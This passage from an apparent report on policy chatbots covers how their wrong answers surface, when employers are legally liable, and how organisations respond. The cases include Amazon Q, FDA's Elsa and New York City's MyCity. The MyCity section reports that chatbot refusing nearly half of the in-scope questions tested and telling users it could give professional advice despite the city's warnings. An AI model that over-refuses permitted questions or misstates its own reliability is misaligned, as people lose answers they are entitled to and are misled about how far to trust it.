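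### Staff reports that reach the press

Staff who know a subject well can recognise a wrong answer before it does any harm. In late 2023 Amazon launched a public preview of Q, a chatbot for businesses that answered questions about Amazon's cloud computing service, among other things. Platformer's *Amazon's Q has 'severe hallucinations' and leaks confidential data in public preview* drew on leaked documents in which employees warned, within three days of the launch, that Q was inventing answers and revealing confidential information, including the locations of data centres and internal discount programmes. One employee graded the problem "sev 2", serious enough to call engineers at night and have them work through the weekend.

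According to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's Q generative AI chatbot leaks location of AWS data centers*, internal Amazon documents describe misleading answers from Q about digital sovereignty, which concerns who controls data and which country's laws apply to it. One employee expected other errors to alarm the legal department. According to another internal document, Q might give out-of-date security information that could put customers' accounts at risk.

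Amazon disputed the most serious charge, that its chatbot Amazon Q had leaked confidential data. A spokesperson first told Platformer that staff were giving feedback through the usual internal channels, which had revealed no security issue. After publication, the company added, "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information."

Amazon and its employees could both be partly right. The documents are good evidence that employees raised an alarm, but they do not prove that every claim was accurate. If Q invented a data centre's location, the answer was false but not a leak. A correct location could have come from public sources, since Data Center Dynamics notes that WikiLeaks published a list of locations in 2018 and that reporters have found others in planning documents. Amazon's denial concerns the leak and does not rule out the wrong answers.

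The employees could judge Q's answers because they knew Amazon's business. The people best able to judge a policy chatbot's answers are the HR, finance and security staff who are responsible for the rules. They are among the least likely to ask it anything, so an employer can't count on them to find errors by chance.

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found errors in their own assistant, Elsa, just as quickly. The FDA launched Elsa in June 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule, for staff ranging from scientific reviewers to investigators. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, called the pilot very successful. Sources at the agency told the health news site STAT that the launch was "rushed", according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule*.

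Two days later, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that Elsa had got the agency's own leadership wrong. FDA staff could easily spot such errors. When asked who ran the FDA, Elsa named Robert Califf, Makary's predecessor. When asked for the chief counsel, it named someone who had left in 2021, although the post was vacant.

One reviewer attributed all of Elsa's errors to its information ending in April 2024. That would explain why Elsa named the wrong commissioner, but not why it named a chief counsel who had left about three years before that date. The same reviewer also uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, and found only two minor mistakes when checking the answers. This fits the case for giving a model the right documents, though it is one person's experience.

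More serious errors took longer to become public. On 23 July, seven weeks after the launch, CNN (2025) reported that Elsa was citing studies that did not exist. Three current employees described invented or misrepresented research, and documents CNN saw supported their accounts. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said. Others found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries. It is unclear how long before the report staff first noticed the invented studies.

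An invented study is harder to spot than a wrongly named commissioner, because the reader has to search for the study to find out that it doesn't exist. An outdated notice period is even harder to spot, because it comes from a real source.

The FDA's managers appear to have had incomplete information about the tool. In his launch video, Makary repeated a reviewer's remark that two or three days' work now took six minutes. When reports of invented studies appeared, he replied that he had not heard those concerns. He also said that staff did not have to use AI tools. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* described the agency's leaders as unfazed. However, the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

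The complaints may have failed to reach Makary because staff did not feel free to make them. The officials who spoke to Al-Faruque asked for anonymity because they feared professional reprisals. Employees who know senior managers are proud of a tool may find it easier to praise it than to report its errors.

Leaks of this kind continue. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts by Meta employees about Muse, which is a public product, not a company policy chatbot. The employees worried that it might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

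### Official inspection

An inspector can discover that an organisation has no reliable way to notice errors. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians enter patient information and ask for a draft note or a summary. These uses are internal but concern clinical records, not VA policy.

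The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how the department managed the tools' risks. The inspectors looked at 135 instructions for the tools, all shared among staff. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising care.

Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) record medical errors and near misses in a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

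The tools had very likely caused some errors. The inspectors cite a study that found fabricated content in AI-written clinical notes at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The study did not necessarily test the VA's tools, but widespread clinical use would likely produce at least some errors and near misses.

A better explanation is that the reporting system did not list AI as a cause. The AI lead at the VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a manager might file a report according to what happened to the patient, without mentioning the AI tool's part in it. In 2025 the centre had asked for AI to be added to the list, but no decision followed. The VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them for errors.

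An HR department can easily have the same gap. It might record a missed deadline as a late application and an unpaid expense as an invalid claim. If neither form asks where the employee got the information, a search of HR's records for "chatbot" will find nothing, even if the chatbot has given many wrong answers.

An organisation can collect many comments about a chatbot without passing them to anyone responsible for investigating harm. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an internal discussion site for feedback on VA GPT had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies over 90 days. But the teams that ran the VA's AI tools had little contact with its patient safety centre, whose AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the department's digital health office.

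Part of the problem was that VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes something new. The VA had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, so they were not subject to the testing and monitoring it required for Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that drafts notes from clinical visits. Most of the clinical instructions that staff had shared served a similar purpose.

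The VA leaders' approach had some basis in government guidance to remove needless barriers to AI, and one leader spoke of pushing risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. But the same guidance required precautions in proportion to the risk. An employer could similarly neglect such precautions by treating a policy chatbot as just a faster way to search the intranet.

The inspectors began work in October 2025 and published a preliminary warning in January 2026, five months before the full report. In response, the VA gave patient safety staff a seat on an AI oversight committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. It accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations in full and the third in principle, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three.

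### How the routes compare

The table compares the routes by which wrong answers come to light. For the feedback button, it uses the example company's old leave page because none of the four cases includes a figure.

| Route | Time taken | Errors it tends to miss | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (Meta) | Less than two hours from the start of the exposure | Small losses, and losses that employees blame on themselves | Management, several days before the public |
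| Staff reports (Amazon Q and Elsa) | Two or three days from launch to the first press reports | Errors that only the owner of a rule would recognise | Colleagues, then management or the press |
| Official inspection (VA) | Three months from the start of the review to the first warning | Individual wrong answers | Inspectors, then management and the public |
| Feedback button (example company) | About eight weeks for one rating | Answers that employees believe | The team that runs the chatbot |

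The short discovery times for Meta, Amazon and the FDA are probably not typical. Errors that nobody has noticed can't be counted, and an error that staff found after a year and quietly corrected is unlikely to reach the press. These cases also involved exposed data, famous companies or a public agency, whereas a wrong answer about carer's leave at an ordinary employer involves none of these.

The routes also bring different errors to light. Harm reveals mistakes that have sudden, visible effects, while knowledgeable staff can catch errors before anyone acts on them. Inspections are better for finding missing records and unclear responsibilities. The example company's old leave page could go undetected for weeks through any of these routes, because each late application looks like an isolated mistake. Planned sampling of answers would not require anyone to suspect an error first.

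How staff can raise concerns partly determines whether managers hear about problems before outsiders do. Meta had a formal scale for grading incidents, and the people who could stop the security problem learned of it before the press did. Amazon employees raised concerns through the company's ticketing system, which gave it a chance to investigate, although the documents leaked within days. At the FDA, some officials who feared reprisals spoke to reporters, and the commissioner said he had not heard the concerns the reporters put to him.

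## When an employer is legally responsible for a chatbot's wrong answer

The Amazon employee who expected Q's errors to alarm the legal department had good reason. A court hearing a claim about wrong advice looks at the specific answer, the person who relied on it and what that person lost, so an employer gains little from showing that its chatbot is right 98% of the time. Chatbot answers also leave a written record, unlike most phone calls to HR. If one employee has a good claim, others who received the same answer may have one too.

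Most materially wrong answers will never lead to a lawsuit, because the loss is small or HR can fix the problem by making an exception. The legal risk comes from the few that cause someone to lose a large sum or a right they cannot get back.

### What the employee has to prove

The usual claim in Canada and England is negligent misrepresentation, which means that someone lost money by reasonably relying on a careless false statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal listed the five elements of the Canadian test, which it took from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada case about what an employer had told a job applicant.

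The table applies the test to the employee at the example company who asked on 14 June about leave starting on 1 September and received the old 30-day rule. It assumes the company grants this leave voluntarily, since a law that guarantees leave may set its own notice period.

| Element | What the employee can argue | What the company can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The company gave staff the chatbot as a source for its own rules | It offered a search aid, not advice |
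| Untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | The rule was 60 days and the chatbot answered 30 | Very little |
| Negligence | HR changed the rule and nobody removed the old page | It had a sound process for removing old pages, which failed once |
| Reasonable reliance | The answer came from the employer's own tool and cited an official page | The new page was on the intranet, and staff had instructions to check |
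| Loss caused by relying on the statement | With the right answer, the employee would have applied by 3 July | HR offered an exception, so the employee lost nothing |

The size of the loss depends on when the employee asked. Someone who applies on 2 August and must give 60 days' notice cannot start leave until 1 October, a month late. This employee asked while they could still have met the deadline, so the wrong answer caused the whole delay. A colleague who asked about the same start date on 10 July had already missed the deadline. With the right answer, that colleague could have started on 8 September, so the chatbot caused only the delay from 8 September to 1 October. Both would also need to show a financial loss, such as paying for a month of childcare.

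### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's wrong answer concerns an airline's public chatbot, not one that answers staff questions about company policy. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the journey.

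Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction on 17 November and spent the next few months asking for the money. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the tool. The parties still could not agree, and Moffatt brought a claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

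Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This argument would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its human staff told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized it more narrowly in his own words, as meaning that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

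Rivers rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, including the chatbot's replies. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another or have to check one against the other.

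The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The airline had produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the figure of about C$380 each way that Moffatt said an agent had given by phone.

The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on documents without an oral hearing. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared defendant might have done better. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, introducing the case to other academics in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, though he expected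 many similar disputes.

The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the decision a milestone, but described it as covering chatbots on publicly available commercial websites, which would not include a staff chatbot. Rivers also based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer, so an employee would need a different basis for the same duty.

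### Wrong advice from HR staff

English courts have already found a basis for holding employers responsible in cases about human advice. In *Lennon v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2004), a London police officer who was about to transfer to the police in Northern Ireland asked a personnel officer whether taking time off between the two posts would affect his housing allowance. She told him it would not. According to Mondaq's *The Employer's Liability for Financial Advice*, she had handled hundreds of transfers and told him to "leave everything to me".

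The officer took three weeks of unpaid leave. Litigation Letter's *Liability for bad advice* reports that this broke his continuity of service and permanently lost him an allowance of £134 a month. A county court awarded him £44,000, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. A payment of that size would exceed what the example company saves from its chatbot in two weeks. The Law Gazette's *Police officer* reports that the court did not consider the claim novel. Police officers have no contract of employment, but the court found the relationship close enough to make a duty of care fair.

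*Lennon* does not require English employers to look after their employees' finances. In *Crossley v Faithful & Gould* (2004), a senior employee resigned because of ill health without realising that he would lose his right to insurance payments. The Court of Appeal held that his employer had no general duty to warn him. The court distinguished his case from one in which an employer takes on the job of giving financial advice and does it carelessly. An employer that launches a policy chatbot moves closer to the second situation, because it has invited employees' questions and answered them.

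A later English case is closer still to a chatbot's wrong answer, because the wrong information came in standard letters. In the High Court's *Corsham & Ors v Police and Crime Commissioner for Essex & Ors* (2019), police officers retired before the age of 55 and returned as civilian staff within a month. Their police authorities had told them that their pension lump sums would be tax free. This was wrong for anyone who returned so soon, and the officers faced large tax charges that they could have avoided by waiting slightly longer to return.

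Mr Justice Morgan held the Avon and Somerset authority liable because it knew it was about to re-employ the two officers from that area and should have known the tax rules. He found that the officers had reasonably relied on the letters and would have postponed their new jobs if they had known the truth. The chief constables had no duty to warn them, as they did not run the pension scheme.

The judge was less certain about sending the same letter to people whose plans the authority did not know. The Essex officers had not shown when their authority learned that they were coming back. He did not rule out liability in their case, but sent the case back to the Pensions Ombudsman, who had first rejected the complaints, for more findings. An employer whose chatbot gives every employee the same general answer is therefore more exposed if it already has the fact that makes the answer wrong, such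 as the employee's country or grade in its HR records. The employer could reply that the chatbot had no access to those records, but Morgan doubted a similar distinction between the authority's roles as employer and as pension administrator, although the parties had not argued the point.

Incomplete answers are harder to classify. In *University of Nottingham v Eyett* (1999), an employee asked what pension he would receive if he retired on 31 July. The university gave an accurate figure but did not mention that he would get more by retiring slightly later. The High Court found no breach of contract. In *Corsham*, by contrast, the missing condition made the statement false. A chatbot that answers "your manager must approve a sabbatical" has left out the notice rule but said nothing untrue. If it answers "you can go once your manager approves", the statement is false, and an English employer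 would find it harder to defend.

### US rules on benefits and leave

In the United States, an employee's chances of holding an employer to a chatbot's wrong answer about a benefit depend heavily on which law governs that benefit. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law, covers most private employers' pension plans and many of their insurance benefits. It requires plans to be in writing, which makes it difficult for employees to rely on an informal statement that contradicts the plan.

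The closest case to one involving a chatbot is *Livick v. The Gillette Co* (2008), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and part of New England. John Livick joined Gillette when it bought his employer, Parker Pen. When Gillette eliminated his job, an HR representative estimated his pension at $2,832 a month, using his Parker Pen start date of 1976 instead of 1996. Livick checked this figure against the company's online pension estimator, which used the same wrong date and gave $2,914. He said he turned down another job because of these estimates. His Gillette pension was actually $789 a month, in addition to $1,047 from the Parker Pen plan.

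Livick lost. The court held that calculating an estimate was a clerical task and did not carry the special duties that ERISA places on people who manage a plan. It also rejected an argument based on estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Livick could not reasonably rely on estimates that contradicted the plan, because the plan was clear, Gillette had sent him letters explaining it, and he accepted that he had understood the rule.

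The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had reached a similar result in 2005 in *Mello v. Sara Lee*. The employee had relied on an executive's assurances and on monthly pension statements that contained a clerical error. But not every ERISA claim about wrong information fails. Justia's *Dawson-Murdock v. National Counseling Group, Inc* (2019) summarises a Fourth Circuit ruling that let a widow pursue her claim that her husband's employer had misinformed him about his life insurance. The court decided only that her allegations were sufficient for the case to continue.

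Leave cases can be more favourable to employees. In *Tilley v. Kalamazoo County Road Commission* (2015), a personnel manual described which staff had rights under the federal Family and Medical Leave Act but omitted the condition that the employer must have at least 50 employees within 75 miles of the person's workplace. Mintz's *Sixth Circuit Finds Faulty Handbook Bars Employer Challenging* (2015) explains that Terry Tilley did not meet this condition. The Thoughtworks sabbatical policy had a similar omission, but in Tilley's case the missing rule determined whether he had any right to the leave at all.

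The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, allowed Tilley to argue estoppel at trial. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Federal Appeals Court Provides Employers With a Harsh Reminder to Carefully Draft* lists what he had to show: a definite misrepresentation, reasonable reliance on it and resulting harm. Carelessness is not on that list, so an employer could lose even if it had written the text carefully. According to JD Supra's *Sixth Circuit Says Ineligible Employee*, other federal appeals courts at the time would not hear a claim under the Act from someone it did not cover, whatever the employer had told them, though that person might still sue under state law.

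People who seek money from the US federal government are in the worst position. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, had asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. A specialist gave him a rule that Congress had changed four years earlier, along with an official form that still contained it. Like the old parental leave page, the form was out of date. Richmond earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

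The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover them, because the Constitution allows the government to pay out only money that Congress has authorised. It also worried that liability for wrong advice might lead agencies to give the public less information. The ruling protects the federal treasury and does not extend to private employers. It can still affect federal staff. In a later claim, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) refused to honour a promise that officials had made to an employee without authority.

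### Whether these cases extend to chatbots

Any statement about when an employer is legally responsible for a policy chatbot's wrong answer is a prediction, because none of the employment cases above involved a chatbot and there is no widely known ruling from 2025 or 2026 on an employee who relied on a policy chatbot. Such a ruling may exist, since small claims often attract no attention and settlements are usually private.

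Courts have given little sign that they would treat software differently. Morgan did not require a personal letter from anyone at the police authority. In *Livick*, the First Circuit applied the same reasoning to the online estimator as to the HR representative, and Rivers treated a chatbot's reply like any other text on a website. An employer would probably fail if it argued that its policy chatbot, rather than the employer, was responsible for the chatbot's answers.

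The employer would have a better chance of arguing that employees should trust a chatbot less than an experienced HR officer. Lennon had a personal assurance from someone who had dealt with hundreds of similar transfers. A chatbot cannot have that experience, and most employees know that such tools make mistakes. But this argument is weaker if the employer has closed other routes to HR support, as IBM did for its managers, because that gives people a strong reason to rely on the chatbot. A company that keeps a staffed HR desk can more plausibly argue that an employee with a lot at stake should have asked a person.

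### Disclaimers, links and instructions to check

Employers commonly put a warning next to the chatbot, as New York City did with MyCity. The warning's legal value depends on how closely it addresses the mistake. One of the Essex letters in *Corsham* told officers that the authority could not give financial advice and that the figures were estimates. The High Court decided that these statements did not disclaim responsibility, because neither withdrew the specific claim that the lump sum was tax free. By the same reasoning, a footer such as "AI can make mistakes" may do little to protect an English employer whose chatbot has stated a definite deadline. English statute also limits how far a business can exclude liability for negligence.

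Gillette's disclaimer was much stronger. Users of the estimator had to pass through a page that repeatedly described the results as estimates, and a notice in capital letters stated that the plan's terms would apply if there was any discrepancy. The First Circuit relied partly on the disclaimer but gave more weight to the plan's clear terms and the letters Livick had received.

Gillette won in *Livick* and Air Canada lost in *Moffatt*, although both companies' websites gave the correct rule. Livick had printed the website's explanation of how Parker Pen pensions were treated, and Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the right page. The outcomes differed partly because ERISA gives the written plan priority, and no such rule governed Moffatt's claim. They also differed because Livick understood the correct rule, while Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which part of the website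 was accurate.

A link therefore protects an employer best when it leads to a single clear, current document that plainly has priority. The link does not help the example company, because its chatbot cites the old page. The company would have to argue that the employee should also have looked for a newer version, although nothing in the answer or on the page suggested that one existed.

An instruction to verify answers has the same weakness. Massachusetts gives its state employees a general-purpose assistant based on ChatGPT, not a policy chatbot. *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* says that they must always verify the assistant's output before using it in official work, and that they "remain responsible for the final result". This is reasonable for a draft report, which the employee may be able to judge, but less reasonable for an unfamiliar leave rule, unless the employee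 knows which source to check it against.

Such an instruction could still affect the outcome. In Canada or England, an employee who ignored a clear order to confirm leave dates with HR would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. The order would be more convincing if it named the decisions that need confirmation and the person to ask. An order to check everything would defeat the purpose of the chatbot, and a judge may doubt that the employer expected staff to obey it.

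### Disciplining staff who followed an answer

Some wrong answers lead employees to harm the company, for example by sharing a customer file through an open link, and the employer may then want to discipline them. Employers in Canada should treat AI like any other work tool, according to the employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe. She told Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) that discipline is appropriate when trained staff ignore a policy or pass on AI output without reviewing it. She distinguished them from employees who follow the rules, use judgment and check the information but still make a mistake.

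Lapointe was discussing staff who use AI to produce their work, and she was giving one practitioner's opinion, not a ruling. Her distinction works well for policy chatbots, but to apply it the employer must find out what a check would have shown. If the employee opened the cited page and it permitted open links, the fault lies with whoever left that page in the index. The case for discipline is stronger if the page prohibited open links and the employee never looked, or if the employee didn't mention that the file contained customer data.

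Punishing an employee for trusting the chatbot could hurt the employer in a later dispute. It suggests that the employer knew the answers were unreliable, which another employee could use as evidence of negligence. Discipline may also discourage employees from reporting errors. In an IBM survey that Canadian HR Reporter cites, 43% of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of HR chiefs believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging its output.

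### Chat logs as evidence

Moffatt's claim succeeded largely because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee can save an answer just as easily, so if the employer keeps no logs, the employee may have the only record.

In the UK, an employer will probably have to disclose relevant logs if a dispute reaches an employment tribunal. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says that tribunals treat anything that records information relevant to the dispute as a document. This is likely to include the prompts typed into an AI tool, the files uploaded to it and its output. The firm's main concern is managers who use AI when deciding to dismiss someone, but the definition would also cover an employee's conversation with a policy chatbot. In a dismissal case, the conversation could help show whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee was guilty of misconduct.

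Disclosure is of little use if the employer has already deleted the record. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for litigation it should have anticipated. Routine deletion of a conversation therefore becomes risky once an employee complains that the chatbot misled them in it, though the rule does not require a company to keep every chat forever. Missing evidence can also count against an employer in British Columbia, where Rivers assumed that Air Canada would have produced its own fare figures if they had supported its case.

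Logs can help the employer too. At the example company, they would show whether the employee asked on 14 June or 10 July, and so how much of the delay the chatbot caused. They might also show that the employee had asked about a different kind of leave, or had seen an instruction to contact HR. Logs need to include the passages the chatbot retrieved and their versions as well as the conversation. Otherwise, the company may be unable to prove where the 30 days came from once HR deletes the old page.

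## How organisations respond, from correction to withdrawal

When HR at the example company learns that the chatbot is still giving the old notice period, it can delete the old page or add a warning. It can also block questions about parental leave, suspend the whole chatbot or withdraw it permanently.

### Five responses, from mildest to most drastic

| Response | What it fixes | What it leaves unfixed |
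|---|---|---|
| Correct the document | Future answers that draw on that page | Other faulty pages, and employees who already have the wrong answer |
| Add a warning | Some employees' readiness to rely on an answer | The answers themselves |
| Block a subject | Known errors on that subject | Errors on other subjects, and questions the block fails to recognise |
| Suspend the tool | All new wrong answers, for as long as the suspension lasts | The cause of the errors, and the loss of correct answers |
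| End the tool | All new wrong answers, and the running costs | Faulty documents, which staff can still find on the intranet |

If the source document was wrong, correcting it removes the cause. But a chatbot that uses RAG answers from an indexed copy, so correcting an intranet page doesn't change its answers until someone updates the index. The old rule may also remain in a PDF handbook or a slide deck. If the model combined two accurate policies wrongly, there may be no page to correct.

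A warning works only if it changes what employees do with an answer. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it gives employees no reason to doubt a particular answer. A specific one, such as "The notice period for parental leave changed on 1 June, so confirm your dates with HR", is more useful because employees learn which answers may be wrong and how to check them.

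To block a subject, developers add a filter that recognises questions about it and replies with the HR desk's contact details. Filters miss some relevant questions and block some unrelated ones. A parental leave filter that looks for the word "leave" would miss "My baby is due in September, when do I tell my manager?" and might refuse a question about leaving the company.

An employer whose chatbot gives the wrong notice period can block the subject immediately, correct the documents and then lift the block. This is safer than correcting the documents alone, because HR might take days to find every copy of the old rule, and the chatbot would keep giving the wrong answer in the meantime.

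The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that covers deactivating a generative AI system, either entirely or for one purpose. According to *Manage*, a chapter of NIST's online playbook on AI risk, switching off may be necessary if the risks exceed the limits the organisation has set, or if the remedy is beyond its capacity, falls short of legal or other standards, or would take too long. A chatbot that gives wrong answers on many subjects, for reasons nobody can identify, probably meets several of these conditions, whereas a single outdated leave page meets none once HR has blocked the chatbot from answering questions about leave.

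### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's handling of its MyCity chatbot is the best documented example of an organisation moving from correction to withdrawal. Unlike the internal chatbots this report covers, MyCity was a public tool that answered business owners' questions about city rules.

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023, though the city's auditors date its launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and a press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, said at a panel in March 2024 that the chatbot had earned people's trust. He alluded to the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares and said, "That can't happen to government."

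On 29 March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of their tests of the chatbot. It had answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which were illegal. It had also answered that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which was illegal except in rare cases. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

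Adams acknowledged the following week that some answers were wrong, but he kept the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the errors to those of MapQuest, an early online map service that improved over time. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

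The comparison with MapQuest is weak because users can help to improve a tool only if they can recognise its errors. A driver who gets bad directions usually finds out within minutes, but an employer who wrongly keeps workers' tips may not find out until a worker complains.

The city's first visible change was a stronger warning. The page already carried a caution that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city now called it "a beta product", told visitors to double-check its answers and advised them not to treat these as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city had evidently not made the chatbot's answers consistent with the new warning. Offenhartz reported that in tests the next day, the chatbot suggested that an employer could fire someone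 for complaining about sexual harassment and answered that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup. Visitors eventually had to accept its limitations before using it. But in March 2025 the city also expanded the chatbot's subject matter with content from 311, its general enquiries service.

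### What the auditors found

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on the MyCity portal appeared on 30 December 2025, two days before a new mayor took office. It covered the whole portal, on which the city had spent more than $100 million, and included one section on the chatbot.

By then one of the main problems was that the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. The city's technology office had reviewed 48 questions within the chatbot's remit and found that it had not answered 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. When auditors asked about rubbish disposal for a restaurant, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. Changing the word order of a question about summer camps, or writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the result.

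The audit does not establish why the chatbot refused so many questions. The limits added after the 2024 reports may have contributed, in which case the chatbot was refusing some questions it would previously have answered wrongly. This would still be an improvement, because people can look elsewhere if they get no answer but may act on a wrong one.

The technology office claimed that the chatbot was over 95% accurate, but it had divided by the number of prompts recorded in its weekly report. The auditors instead divided by the number of questions users had asked, and calculated that accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office's figure also left out answers that its staff had marked as having room for improvement.

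User ratings caused a similar dispute. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative. The technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. Dividing by all responses treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' percentage doesn't measure the error rate either, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. An employer that plans to withdraw its chatbot above a certain error rate should therefore decide in advance how it will calculate that rate.

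The auditors recommended red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The technology office rejected the recommendation, saying it already did this. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller published with the full audit, the office described weekly reviews of the chatbot's answers and argued that the auditors had relied on isolated examples. The only test record it supplied with its reply was a one-page summary from 2023, too brief for the auditors to judge what the test had covered. More than two years after launch, the office had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

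### Why the city removed it

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. At a press conference on 28 January about the city's $12 billion budget gap, he justified ending the chatbot by saying that it was "functionally unusable" and was costing around half a million dollars, according to Vice (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down, 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice. A notice on the page said that the beta test had ended and directed visitors to NYC.gov, the city's main website.

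Unusable answers would be reason enough to remove the chatbot even if it cost nothing to run. The case for closing it to save money depends on how much spending the city could still avoid, which is unclear. The Markup reports that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000, close to Mamdani's figure, but closing the tool would not recover that money. It also reports that nobody had established the cost of maintaining the chatbot.

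Half a million dollars is also only about 0.004% of $12 billion, and Mamdani himself said it could not bridge the gap. But if it was an annual cost, and July and August 2025 were typical months, the city paid about $38 per question ($500,000 ÷ 13,200 questions).

According to Mamdani's spokesperson, a member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports of wrong answers and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. The errors brought the tool to the new administration's attention, and the budget gap prompted it to act. But the errors had been public for nearly two years under Adams, who had launched the chatbot and promised to make it the best in the world. The lesson for employers is that the person who championed a chatbot should not be the only one with the power to withdraw it.

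The chatbot's removal left open how the city would handle errors in its other AI tools. *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (City & State, July 2026) reported that the city was expanding some of them. A new office to take complaints about the city's algorithms and arrange corrections was due by June, but there was no sign that it existed.

### IBM's AskHR

IBM kept its internal policy chatbot, AskHR, when employee satisfaction collapsed. It had previously built 25 separate HR chatbots. Many worked well, but employees had to search elsewhere when a question fell outside one chatbot's subject, so IBM combined them. Hardly anyone used AskHR in 2017, because staff could still walk down the hall to an HR colleague or get an answer by email within 24 hours, according to IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*.

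The company closed those routes in 2018, and its HR satisfaction score fell from +19 to −35. IBM's *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR*, written for chief human resources officers, says the company then had to decide whether to "ride out the -35". It adds that not every company has the culture to do so.

Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief human resources officer, told Burleigh (2024), in *The CHRO of IBM reveals what went wrong*, that the company had planned the change from the HR team's point of view. IBM began asking managers what they liked about AskHR and how to improve it. They liked getting immediate answers that took account of their own career data. IBM made the answers more concise and more personal, and added help with job transfers and practice for difficult conversations. Employees with a sensitive problem can arrange to meet someone from HR, and people still handle cases of poor performance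 and misconduct.

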